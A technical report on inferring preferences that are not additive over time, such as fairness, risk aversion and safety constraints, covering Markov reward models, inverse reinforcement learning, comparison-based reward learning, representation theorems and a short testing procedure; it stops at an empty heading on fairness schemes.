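# Inferring preferences that do not add up over time, including fairness and safety goals

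## How preferences over sequences are usually modelled and inferred

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do, or from which of two things they pick. Economists and psychologists know it as the study of revealed preferences. In machine learning it mostly concerns behaviour over many steps, such as driving a car, treating a patient or sharing out supplies. People use it when they want an AI system to pursue a goal that nobody can reliably write down. In this report, the decision maker is the person, group or machine with the preferences, and the learning agent is the AI system that infers those preferences or is trained to act on them.

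Nearly all methods assume that each step has its own value and that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its steps. This assumption is often harmless. But if a decision maker cares about sharing things fairly, keeping total damage under a limit or avoiding gambles, the value of a step can depend on what happened earlier or on the overall pattern of outcomes.

A small problem shows most of the difficulties. In each round, one item arrives and the decision maker gives it to person A or person B. The description of the situation includes the round number but not who received earlier items. Over two rounds, the possible histories are AA, AB, BA and BB, where AB means that A got the first item and B got the second.

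### The decision process and its sum of rewards

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau, \mu_0, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

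A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier steps. Following a policy produces a trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The Markov reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each step that depends only on the current state and action. Some definitions also let it depend on the next state, but if the transition function is fixed, averaging over next states gives an equivalent $r(s,a)$.

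The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

and a policy's score is its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[G(\xi)]$, the average over the trajectories that it might produce. An objective is additive if it ranks policies by $J$ for some Markov reward.

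Suppose an item given to A is worth 3, an item given to B is worth 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then AB has a return of $3 + 0.9 \times 2 = 4.8$ and BA has a return of $2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.7$. These returns differ only because of timing. AA has a return of 5.7 and BB has a return of 3.8.

There is a second way to write the same score, and much of the theory of non-additive objectives rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is

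$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a),$$

the discounted share of time that the policy is expected to spend on each state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one; some authors, Skalse and Abate among them, leave it out. To get from expected return to occupancy, write the expectation at each step as a sum over state-action pairs and then swap the order of the two sums, which is legitimate when the reward is bounded:

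$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a).$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the derivation line by line. The right-hand side is linear in $d^\pi$ because it multiplies each share of time by a fixed reward and adds the results. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that it is not linear in the policy. Changing the action in an early state also changes how often later states occur, so probabilities get multiplied together.

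The identity holds in the example. Suppose the decision maker chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin in each of two rounds. The occupancy measure assigns 0.05 to each action in round one, 0.045 to each action in round two, and the remaining 0.81 to a "finished" state with zero reward. With rewards of 3 and 2 for the two actions, the weighted sum is 0.475. Dividing by $1 - \gamma = 0.1$ gives 4.75, which is the average of the four returns above.

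Two consequences of linearity matter later. First, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and a linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. The corners belong to deterministic policies, so for any reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact. Second, every Markov reward gives the same expected return to lotteries with the same occupancy measure. For example, if one coin toss decides between AA and BB, and another decides between AB and BA, A has an even chance of the item in each round of both lotteries, so their occupancy measures are identical.

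### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the IRL problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

To go from behaviour to reward, an IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the decision maker's policy comes from the reward. Skalse and Abate list three standard ones. The simplest takes the policy to be optimal. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

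$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the decision maker maximises expected return plus a bonus at each step for keeping the choice of action random. Skalse and Abate defend this seemingly odd psychological assumption by arguing that a traveller with limited attention may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. The bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

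Even with perfect data and the simplest of these models, the answer is a set of rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible set for an optimal decision maker with occupancy measure $d_e$ as the rewards satisfying

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_e(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d(s,a) \quad \text{for every achievable } d,$$

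together with a normalisation that fixes the scale. (If the decision maker is imperfect, they allow a shortfall of up to some declared $\epsilon$, and they intersect the sets from several demonstrators.) A constant reward always qualifies, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell already saw this degeneracy as a key issue, and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals.

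Suppose a decision maker gives the first item to A and the second to B, producing AB. The feasible set contains every reward that ranks A at least as high as B in round one and B at least as high as A in round two. If the decision maker wants equal shares and the first item goes to B by accident, they would give the next item to A. A learning agent that had settled on "round two is for B" would give it to B again and produce BB, even though its reward fitted the demonstration perfectly. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markov reward. A perfect fit to one such policy is therefore no evidence that the objective is additive.

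This is called partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data leave several different objectives in the feasible set. In Skalse and Abate's framework, a data source is a function $f$ from rewards to observations, and two rewards with $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ are indistinguishable from that source. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. It is harmless if someone wants only an optimal policy and all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate find it harmless under each of the three standard behavioural models if the learning agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but they cannot guarantee this for a new environment. More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for the entropy-based model, demonstrations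 under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

A separate problem is misspecification, a mismatch between the behavioural model that the method assumes and the way the decision maker really chooses. More data do not fix it. If the true process is $g$ and the method assumes $f$, the method converges on a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, which may be far from the true reward $R^*$. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some mismatches, but that even a mildly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors. People also discount the future in ways that the exponential formula does not match, and they tend to dislike risk. The problem is more fundamental if the objective is not a sum, because the true objective is then not among the candidates.

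### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Many goals are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. Reward learning from comparisons, also known as preference-based reinforcement learning, therefore shows a judge two pieces of behaviour and asks which is better. The usual statistical model is that of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Setting the strength of a trajectory to the exponential of its return gives

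$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp G(\xi_1)}{\exp G(\xi_1) + \exp G(\xi_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(G(\xi_2) - G(\xi_1)\right)}.$$

Suppose A has a reward of 3, B has a reward of 2, and there is no discounting. AA then has a return of 6 and AB a return of 5, so the model predicts that the judge picks AA over AB 73 per cent of the time. BB has a return of 4, so the model predicts that the judge picks AA over BB 88 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference in returns, so rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same predictions for sequences of equal length. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure.

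Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work for video games and simulated robots. Judges compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network estimated the reward at each step, and these rewards were added up along each clip without discounting. The network was trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving low probability to the judges' actual choices. At the same time, a second network learned a policy from the estimated reward. The fitted model allowed for mistakes by including a 10 per cent chance that a judge answered at random. Judges had to assess less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

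This method uses a sum only to compute the score for each item in Bradley and Terry's formula. The formula does not require that score to be built from separate rewards for separate steps. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations, modelled with a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step). Later work has continued to sum rewards. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model takes over as judge of a simulated robot arm and ranks whole groups of scenes as well as pairs, but the goal is still a discounted sum of rewards.

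Misspecification can be easy to miss here because the formula already allows for error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets the probabilities as a model of a noisy judge. Under that interpretation, the 27 per cent of answers that favour AB over AA are mistakes, but some of them may come from judges who would rather see both people get something.

### Three ways in which an objective can fail to be a sum

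A preference depends on history when the same action in the same state deserves a different value after a different past. In a shared flat, for example, whose turn it is to wash up tonight depends on who did it last night, which the pile of plates doesn't show. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses a close relative of the running example, in which someone hands out 24 doughnuts one at a time to three children. The children eat the doughnuts immediately, so the only way to tell whether the division was fair is to count back through the history. If the state includes a tally of past items, an ordinary reward for each step may be enough, so "non-additive" always means non-additive on the given states.

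An objective can also fail to be a sum because it is non-linear in the total. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Skalse and Abate use this example in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* to explain risk aversion. The dollars still add up to a total, $G$, but the decision maker maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, where $u$ is a non-linear function. If $u$ is the square root, the certain sum scores about 949 and the gamble about 707.

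The curve may instead apply to the occupancy measure. A night watchman should spread his visits over a whole building, so an extra visit to a room is worth less the more often he already goes there. A fixed reward per visit cannot represent this. Zahavy and colleagues study a broad family of such goals, in which the decision maker minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure. The family includes exploring an environment evenly, imitating an expert's pattern of visits, and collecting reward under a limit on expected cost.

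The third source of trouble is a non-linear combination of several people's returns. Parents planning a holiday may judge each plan by how much the less happy child will enjoy it. Even if each child's enjoyment is a sum over the days, the parents' objective need not be. A rule that turns several people's utilities into one score is a welfare function, and Alamdari and colleagues give the sum, the minimum and the product as well-known examples. If each item is worth 1 to whoever receives it, AA gives the two people 2 and 0, while AB gives them 1 and 1. The sum is 2 in both cases, but the minimum and the product are both 0 for AA and 1 for AB. A weighted sum causes no difficulty, because weighting and adding the two people's rewards at every step gives a single Markov reward.

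These categories overlap, as the lottery between AA and BB shows. Each person expects one item from the lottery. Taking the minimum of the expected amounts gives it a score of 1, the same as a certain AB, and this objective is a non-linear function of the occupancy measure. Taking the minimum after the coin has landed gives it a score of 0, because one person always gets nothing, and this objective depends on the history.

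## Testing whether an additive reward is enough

Two questions can be enough to show that no Markov reward fits someone's preferences. In the two-round problem, the questions are whether they prefer AB or AA, and whether they prefer BA or BB. Someone who wants both people to get something will answer AB and BA.

Suppose an item for A earns a reward $r(A)$ and an item for B earns $r(B)$. AB and AA both begin with an item for A, so that reward cancels, and choosing AB over AA means $r(B) > r(A)$. BA and BB both begin with an item for B, so choosing BA over BB means $r(A) > r(B)$. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions.

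Letting the rewards vary by round doesn't help, because both answers concern the rewards in round two:

$$r_1(A) + \gamma r_2(B) > r_1(A) + \gamma r_2(A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_2(B) > r_2(A),$$

$$r_1(B) + \gamma r_2(A) > r_1(B) + \gamma r_2(B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_2(A) > r_2(B).$$

Using a different discount at each step, or even one discount after an item for A and another after an item for B, doesn't help either, because dividing an inequality by a positive number never reverses it. A discount of zero would make the person indifferent about round two, and a negative one would mean that giving the first item to B makes everything good afterwards bad.

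The contradiction arises only if the state in round two is the same no matter who got the first item. If the state included a tally, each tally would have its own pair of round-two rewards, and an additive reward could fit both answers.

People make mistakes, so one pair of answers is weak evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model with an additive reward, the first item cancels and the judge favours B in round two with the same probability $p$ in both questions. The probability that the judge answers AB and BA is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 per cent. If the judge answers each question five times, independently, the probability of getting these answers every time is below 0.1 per cent.

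### Tasks that no reward can express

These two answers bear on a long dispute in reinforcement learning about Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must write a reward for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can express what she wants as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found a task that no Markov reward can express.

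One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Another is almost the running example. There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. In terms of items, AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. But every Markov reward satisfies

$$J(AA) + J(BB) = J(AB) + J(BA),$$

because each side contains each action once in each round. If AB and BA are both optimal, AA and BB must be optimal too. A reward cannot even put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, since the two pairs have the same average.

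Some tasks become possible if Alice doesn't need the acceptable policies to be equally good. For example, AA, AB and BA all satisfy "Give A at least one item". No reward makes exactly these three optimal, by the same equation. But a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B makes all three better than BB, which may be all she needs. Other tasks remain impossible even if Alice can also choose the discount factor or the transition function.

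Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finite environments that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It computes the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and of every other policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and maximises $\epsilon$, the minimum margin by which that return exceeds the return of each of the other policies. Return is linear in the rewards, so this is a linear program. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is not positive, no reward works. In the running example, the conditions are $J(AA) + \epsilon \le J(AB)$, $J(BB) + \epsilon \le J(AB)$ and $J(AB) = J(BA)$. Adding the two inequalities and using the equation above gives $\epsilon \le 0$.

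They also ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Failures therefore aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but these fractions are a poor guide to how often real goals will lack a suitable reward, because people don't choose their goals at random.

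### What an additive reward requires of preferences

Counterexamples show that an additive reward cannot represent some preferences, and representation theorems give the exact conditions under which it can. These theorems start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for preferences between lotteries. Here, a lottery is a set of trajectories with a probability for each.

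Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity means that if $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$. Independence means that if the decision maker prefers $L$ to $M$, they still do after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. A decision maker satisfies all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$. This function is unique except for its scale and zero point.

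So far, $u$ gives a number to each whole trajectory and says nothing about single steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore add a memorylessness axiom. If two lotteries begin in the same state, the decision maker must rank them the same way whatever path led to that state. Someone who answers AB and BA in the two-question test violates this axiom. Someone who satisfies it has a utility function of the form

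$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where $t$ is the first step, $\tau$ is the rest of the trajectory and $m(t)$ is a positive multiplier. The proof is short. The decision maker ranks all futures the same way with or without $t$ in front of them. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and zero point. The change in zero point is $r(t)$ and the change in scale is $m(t)$.

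Because of the multiplier, memoryless preferences can't always be written as a sum of rewards. Suppose a decision maker's utilities are 0 for AA, 2 for AB, 2 for BA and 3 for BB. They prefer to give the second item to B whoever got the first, so they pass the two-question test. But doing so adds 2 to the utility if A got the first item and only 1 if B did. In the formula above, giving B the first item earns a reward of 2 and halves the value of what follows.

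To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. Take two pasts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that end in the same state, and two lotteries $L$ and $M$ that start from it. Write $[X, N]$ for a lottery that yields $X$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. Whatever the probability $p$ and the lotteries $N$ and $K$, the axiom requires

$$[\tau_1 L,\, N] \succsim [\tau_1 M,\, K] \quad \text{exactly when} \quad [\tau_2 L,\, N] \succsim [\tau_2 M,\, K],$$

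where $\tau_1 L$ is the past $\tau_1$ followed by $L$, and $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". $N$ and $K$ act as a yardstick. By varying them, one can measure how much better $L$ is than $M$. The axiom therefore says that the past must not change the strength of a preference, whereas memorylessness only says that the past must not change its direction.

The axiom is hard to judge in this form, but in the two-round problem it implies that the decision maker must be indifferent between a fair coin toss between AA and BB and one between AB and BA. The person with utilities of 0, 2, 2 and 3 isn't indifferent, because the coin tosses are worth 1.5 and 2. Given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this swap test is also sufficient when there are only two rounds. If $u(AA) + u(BB) = u(AB) + u(BA)$, then $u$ can be written as the sum of a number for the first item and a number for the second.

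Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, extend this approach to discounting. Their axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, says that for every step $t$ and all lotteries $X$ and $Y$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot X) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot Y) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X,$$

where $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". In words, putting $t$ in front of both $X$ and $Y$ multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever $X$ and $Y$ are. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and two futures are equally likely, the decision maker doesn't mind which of them has to wait for $t$ to happen first.

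With the earlier rewards of 3 and 2 and a discount of 0.9, AA is worth 5.7 and AB is worth 4.8. The gap of 0.9 equals the discount times the gap of 1 between a single item for A and a single item for B. The decision maker should therefore be indifferent between two lotteries, each worth about 3.95. One offers a 10 in 19 chance of AA and otherwise a single item for B. The other offers a 10 in 19 chance of AB and otherwise a single item for A.

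The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues says that preferences satisfy the four original axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference if and only if

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for some reward $r$ and some discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. To get from the axioms to the formula, let $Y$ be the empty history and set its utility to zero. The indifference then becomes $u(t \cdot X) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(X)$, and $u(t)$ is the reward for $t$. The authors show that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, and to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number.

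In this theorem, the discount may depend on what just happened. Silviu Pitis had already derived such a discount from different axioms in 2019, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) starts from his result. Most inference methods instead fix one discount for all steps. The swap test can detect a discount that depends on who gets the first item, because the two coin tosses must be equally good if the discount is the same for either recipient.

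### Does this settle the reward hypothesis?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that Sutton's hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the five axioms, given some assumptions about what the hypothesis means, but they neither accept nor reject it outright. For example, they assume that a decision maker prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, the decision maker always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural choice but stress that it is one of several. They compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. So what rewards can express depends on how one defines the correspondence between rewards and preferences.

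In one of the original counterexamples, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another although the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because both policies produce the same histories. The counterexample in which each state needs a different action is more serious because it violates temporal $\gamma$-indifference itself. Whether it counts against the hypothesis depends on whether such a goal is reasonable, and wanting two people to get one item each seems reasonable.

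There is also much psychological evidence that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from acting on it, so people may have consistent goals but pursue them badly. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it helps little with preference inference, because the learning agent sees only people's choices and has to decide which are mistakes.

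### Goals built from several returns

The axioms apply to any preference, which makes them general but awkward to use. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate start from the kinds of goal that people actually write down. Suppose there are $k$ reward functions, with expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$, and the objective ranks policies by some rule that uses only these returns. Their first theorem says that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

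$$r(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i(s,a).$$

The proof uses the fact that $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and the expected return $J$ of the single reward are all linear functions of the occupancy measure. Because the rule uses only $J_1, \dots, J_k$, two policies that agree on all of these must also agree on $J$. Some policy has an occupancy measure from which a small step in any direction the environment allows leads to the occupancy measure of another policy, so $J$ stays constant along any such direction in which $J_1, \dots, J_k$ all stay constant. By a standard fact of linear algebra, $J$ is then a weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$ plus a constant.

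Most of the obvious rules are not weighted sums. Skalse and Abate examine four of them and work out when a single reward is enough.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first return, using the second to break ties, then the third, and so on | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
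| Maximin | By the smallest return | The same reward gives the smallest return under every policy |
| Threshold-counting | By how many returns reach their thresholds | Each threshold is one that every policy reaches or one that no policy reaches |
| Constrained | By the first return until it reaches a limit, and by the second return after that | The two rewards rank policies alike, every policy reaches the limit, or no policy gets beyond it |

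In each of these exceptions, the non-additive part of the rule makes no difference. For example, if B gets less than A whatever the decision maker does, maximising the minimum of their returns means maximising B's return.

In the two-round problem without discounting, the expected numbers of items satisfy $J_A + J_B = 2$, so the maximin objective, $\min(J_A, J_B)$, is largest at $J_A = 1$ and falls on either side. A weighted sum of the two equals $2w_B + (w_A - w_B)J_A$. This is linear in $J_A$, so no choice of weights makes it peak at $J_A = 1$.

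Several rewards kept separate can express much more than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it. For example, one reward can count A's items and another B's. Requiring each total to be at least 1 accepts AB and BA and excludes AA and BB, which no single reward can do.

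### The parallel with Harsanyi

John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. He assumed that each person maximises the expected value of their own utility function, and that the group does the same with its own. He also assumed that if two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Replacing outcomes with trajectories, individual utilities with the separate returns, and the group's utility with the return from the single reward gives the result of Skalse and Abate.

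Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof for their theorem because, as they point out, Harsanyi's result doesn't generally hold in their setting. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every possible lottery over them. A decision process can have infinitely many trajectories, and the only lotteries available are those that some policy produces.

Some people read Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for adding up everyone's welfare, but one can also read it as a reason to doubt that a fair group should satisfy the independence axiom. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection. He thought a lottery might be better because it gives everyone a fair chance.

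Someone who maximises the smaller expected number of items is indifferent between AA and BB. By independence, a coin toss between the two should be no better than BB for certain, yet this person rates the coin toss as highly as AB.

A decision maker who takes the minimum after the coin has landed satisfies independence, because they maximise the expected value of a utility over whole histories, but they violate memorylessness. Both decision makers give the same answers in the two-question test, so telling them apart requires a question about lotteries.

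Constrained objectives can violate independence too. Suppose one plan stays within a limit on expected damage, and another earns more reward but exceeds the limit, so the decision maker prefers the first. If both plans are mixed with the same very safe alternative, both mixtures may fall within the limit. The decision maker then prefers the mixture containing the second plan, because it earns more reward. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and another that violates continuity.

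### Attitudes to risk

In ordinary utility theory, one can model caution by applying a curve to the original utility, such as the square root in the $900,000 example. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that Markov rewards don't allow this. If two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns satisfy

$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a, \qquad b > 0.$$

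Only the scale and zero point can differ. This excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic curves that economists commonly use for risk aversion.

The condition on the discount ensures that many trajectories tie, meaning that they have equal returns. If a trajectory uses only two kinds of step, its return depends on how much discounted time it spends on each. When $\gamma \ge 0.5$, we can arrange the steps to split that time in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. This produces so many ties that any reward preserving all of them must be a rescaled version of the original. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem also holds below 0.5, but in practice the discount is usually at least 0.9.

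Once an additive model has been fitted to how someone ranks all guaranteed sequences, its predictions of their choices between gambles are therefore fixed, even though people with the same ranking can choose differently between gambles.

The theorem considers every conceivable trajectory, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this matters. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history and a Markov reward can reproduce any curve. But writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another environment.

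### Goals about what remains possible

Some instructions concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back but not to use it. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal tasks and represent them by a reward $r(s, a, \tau)$ that may depend on the transition function $\tau$. They prove in their third theorem that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on $\tau$ makes no real difference.

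If a robot must always be able to get back to its charger, and a door in its building locks behind it, the right reward penalises going through that door. In an otherwise identical building where the door opens from both sides, the same penalty would keep the robot out of a safe room. A learning agent that watches people avoid the door in the first building cannot tell whether they dislike the room or the lock.

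Such goals are useful when an agent trains in a simulator. If the agent has learned to avoid states from which it could easily reach danger, it is less likely to come to harm when the simulator has underestimated a risk. In a related result about tasks in general, Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

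### Two defences of the additive reward

The usual defence of additive rewards is that one can always write a reward that makes the desired behaviour optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, by giving the agent +1 whenever it does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise. If "goal" just means "best policy of this kind", the reward hypothesis is true and rather trivial.

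But such a reward can rank the other policies badly. Suppose there are four rounds, the decision maker wants equal shares, and the chosen policy produces ABAB. The recipe gives ABAB a score of 4. BABA is just as fair, but it differs from ABAB in every round and scores −4, the lowest possible score. AAAA matches ABAB in two rounds and scores 0, although B gets nothing. If training stops before the agent has found ABAB, the agent will have learned to prefer AAAA to BABA. Skalse and Abate insist on ranking all policies because a learning agent rarely finds the true optimum in a complex environment such as robotics.

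The recipe also fails when the policy must be random. If tossing a coin in every round is optimal under some Markov reward, then always giving everything to A is optimal too, because that policy uses only actions the coin toss could have led to. Skalse and Abate make the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

A better defence is to add the history to the state. Bowling and colleagues show that this always works for a decision maker who satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

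$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

If someone scores an outcome by the smallest number of items anyone has at the end, giving the second item to B is worth 1 when A got the first item and 0 otherwise.

A full history is a very large state. After 20 rounds there are more than a million possible histories, and a learning agent will never see most of them. A tally has only 21 possible values by then, but using one requires already knowing that only totals matter. A tally isn't enough if the decision maker cares about taking turns, because the next item should go to A after AB and to B after BA, although the tally is the same. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a summary of the past in its axioms, along with a rule for updating it after each step, but takes both as given.

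The two-question test can check a proposed summary by taking two histories that the summary treats as the same and asking whether the decision maker would rank their continuations differently. The tally treats AB and BA as the same, so one would compare ABA with ABB, and BAA with BAB. Someone who wants to take turns prefers ABA and BAB, which shows that the tally leaves out the order of past choices, which matters to them.

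Making the reward depend on the history doesn't fix every kind of failure. A decision maker who maximises the smaller of the expected numbers of As and Bs gives AA and BB the same score but prefers a coin toss between them. Even if the reward depends on the entire history, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for AA and BB, so it can't be higher than both.

### A short procedure

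Before asking any questions, the tester writes down what the state records and finds two histories that lead to the same state. In the two-round problem, one history gives the first item to A and the other gives it to B.

1. **Compare certain sequences.** Ask about AB and AA, then about BA and BB, and repeat both questions to allow for mistakes. If the preferred second item depends on who got the first, no Markov reward on these states will fit, with any positive discount.
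2. **Offer a coin toss between two sequences.** Ask how a coin toss between AA and BB compares with each of them for certain. If the decision maker likes the coin toss more than either, they violate independence, and adding history to the state will not help. The objective has to depend on expected amounts or on the probabilities themselves. If the coin toss ranks between AA and BB, a utility for whole histories is still possible.
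3. **Repair the state if necessary.** If the first step found a reversal and the second found no violation, add a record of whatever seems to matter. Then repeat the first step with histories that the new state still treats as the same.
4. **Compare two coin tosses.** Once no reversals remain, ask about a coin toss between AA and BB and one between AB and BA. With an enlarged state, use any two histories that lead to the same state and any two continuations. A clear preference rules out a sum with a fixed discount, though a reward with a multiplier may still fit. In the original two-round problem, indifference leaves the additive reward standing. In longer problems, it does so only for the histories and continuations in the question.
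5. **Change the environment.** Describe the same sequences again, but make one of the steps irreversible. If the ranking changes, the goal is partly about what remains possible, and a reward inferred in one environment may be wrong in the next.

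## Stating a fairness goal over time

Someone who rules out an additive reward still has to state the goal in another form. "Share the items fairly" doesn't specify whether people should have equal shares at the end or throughout, whether a late advantage can make up for an early disadvantage, or whether tossing a fair coin for the items is as good as dividing them evenly. Two decision makers who both care about fairness can disagree on these points, and a learning agent that makes the wrong assumptions about them will misinterpret their choices.

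### Fairness schemes

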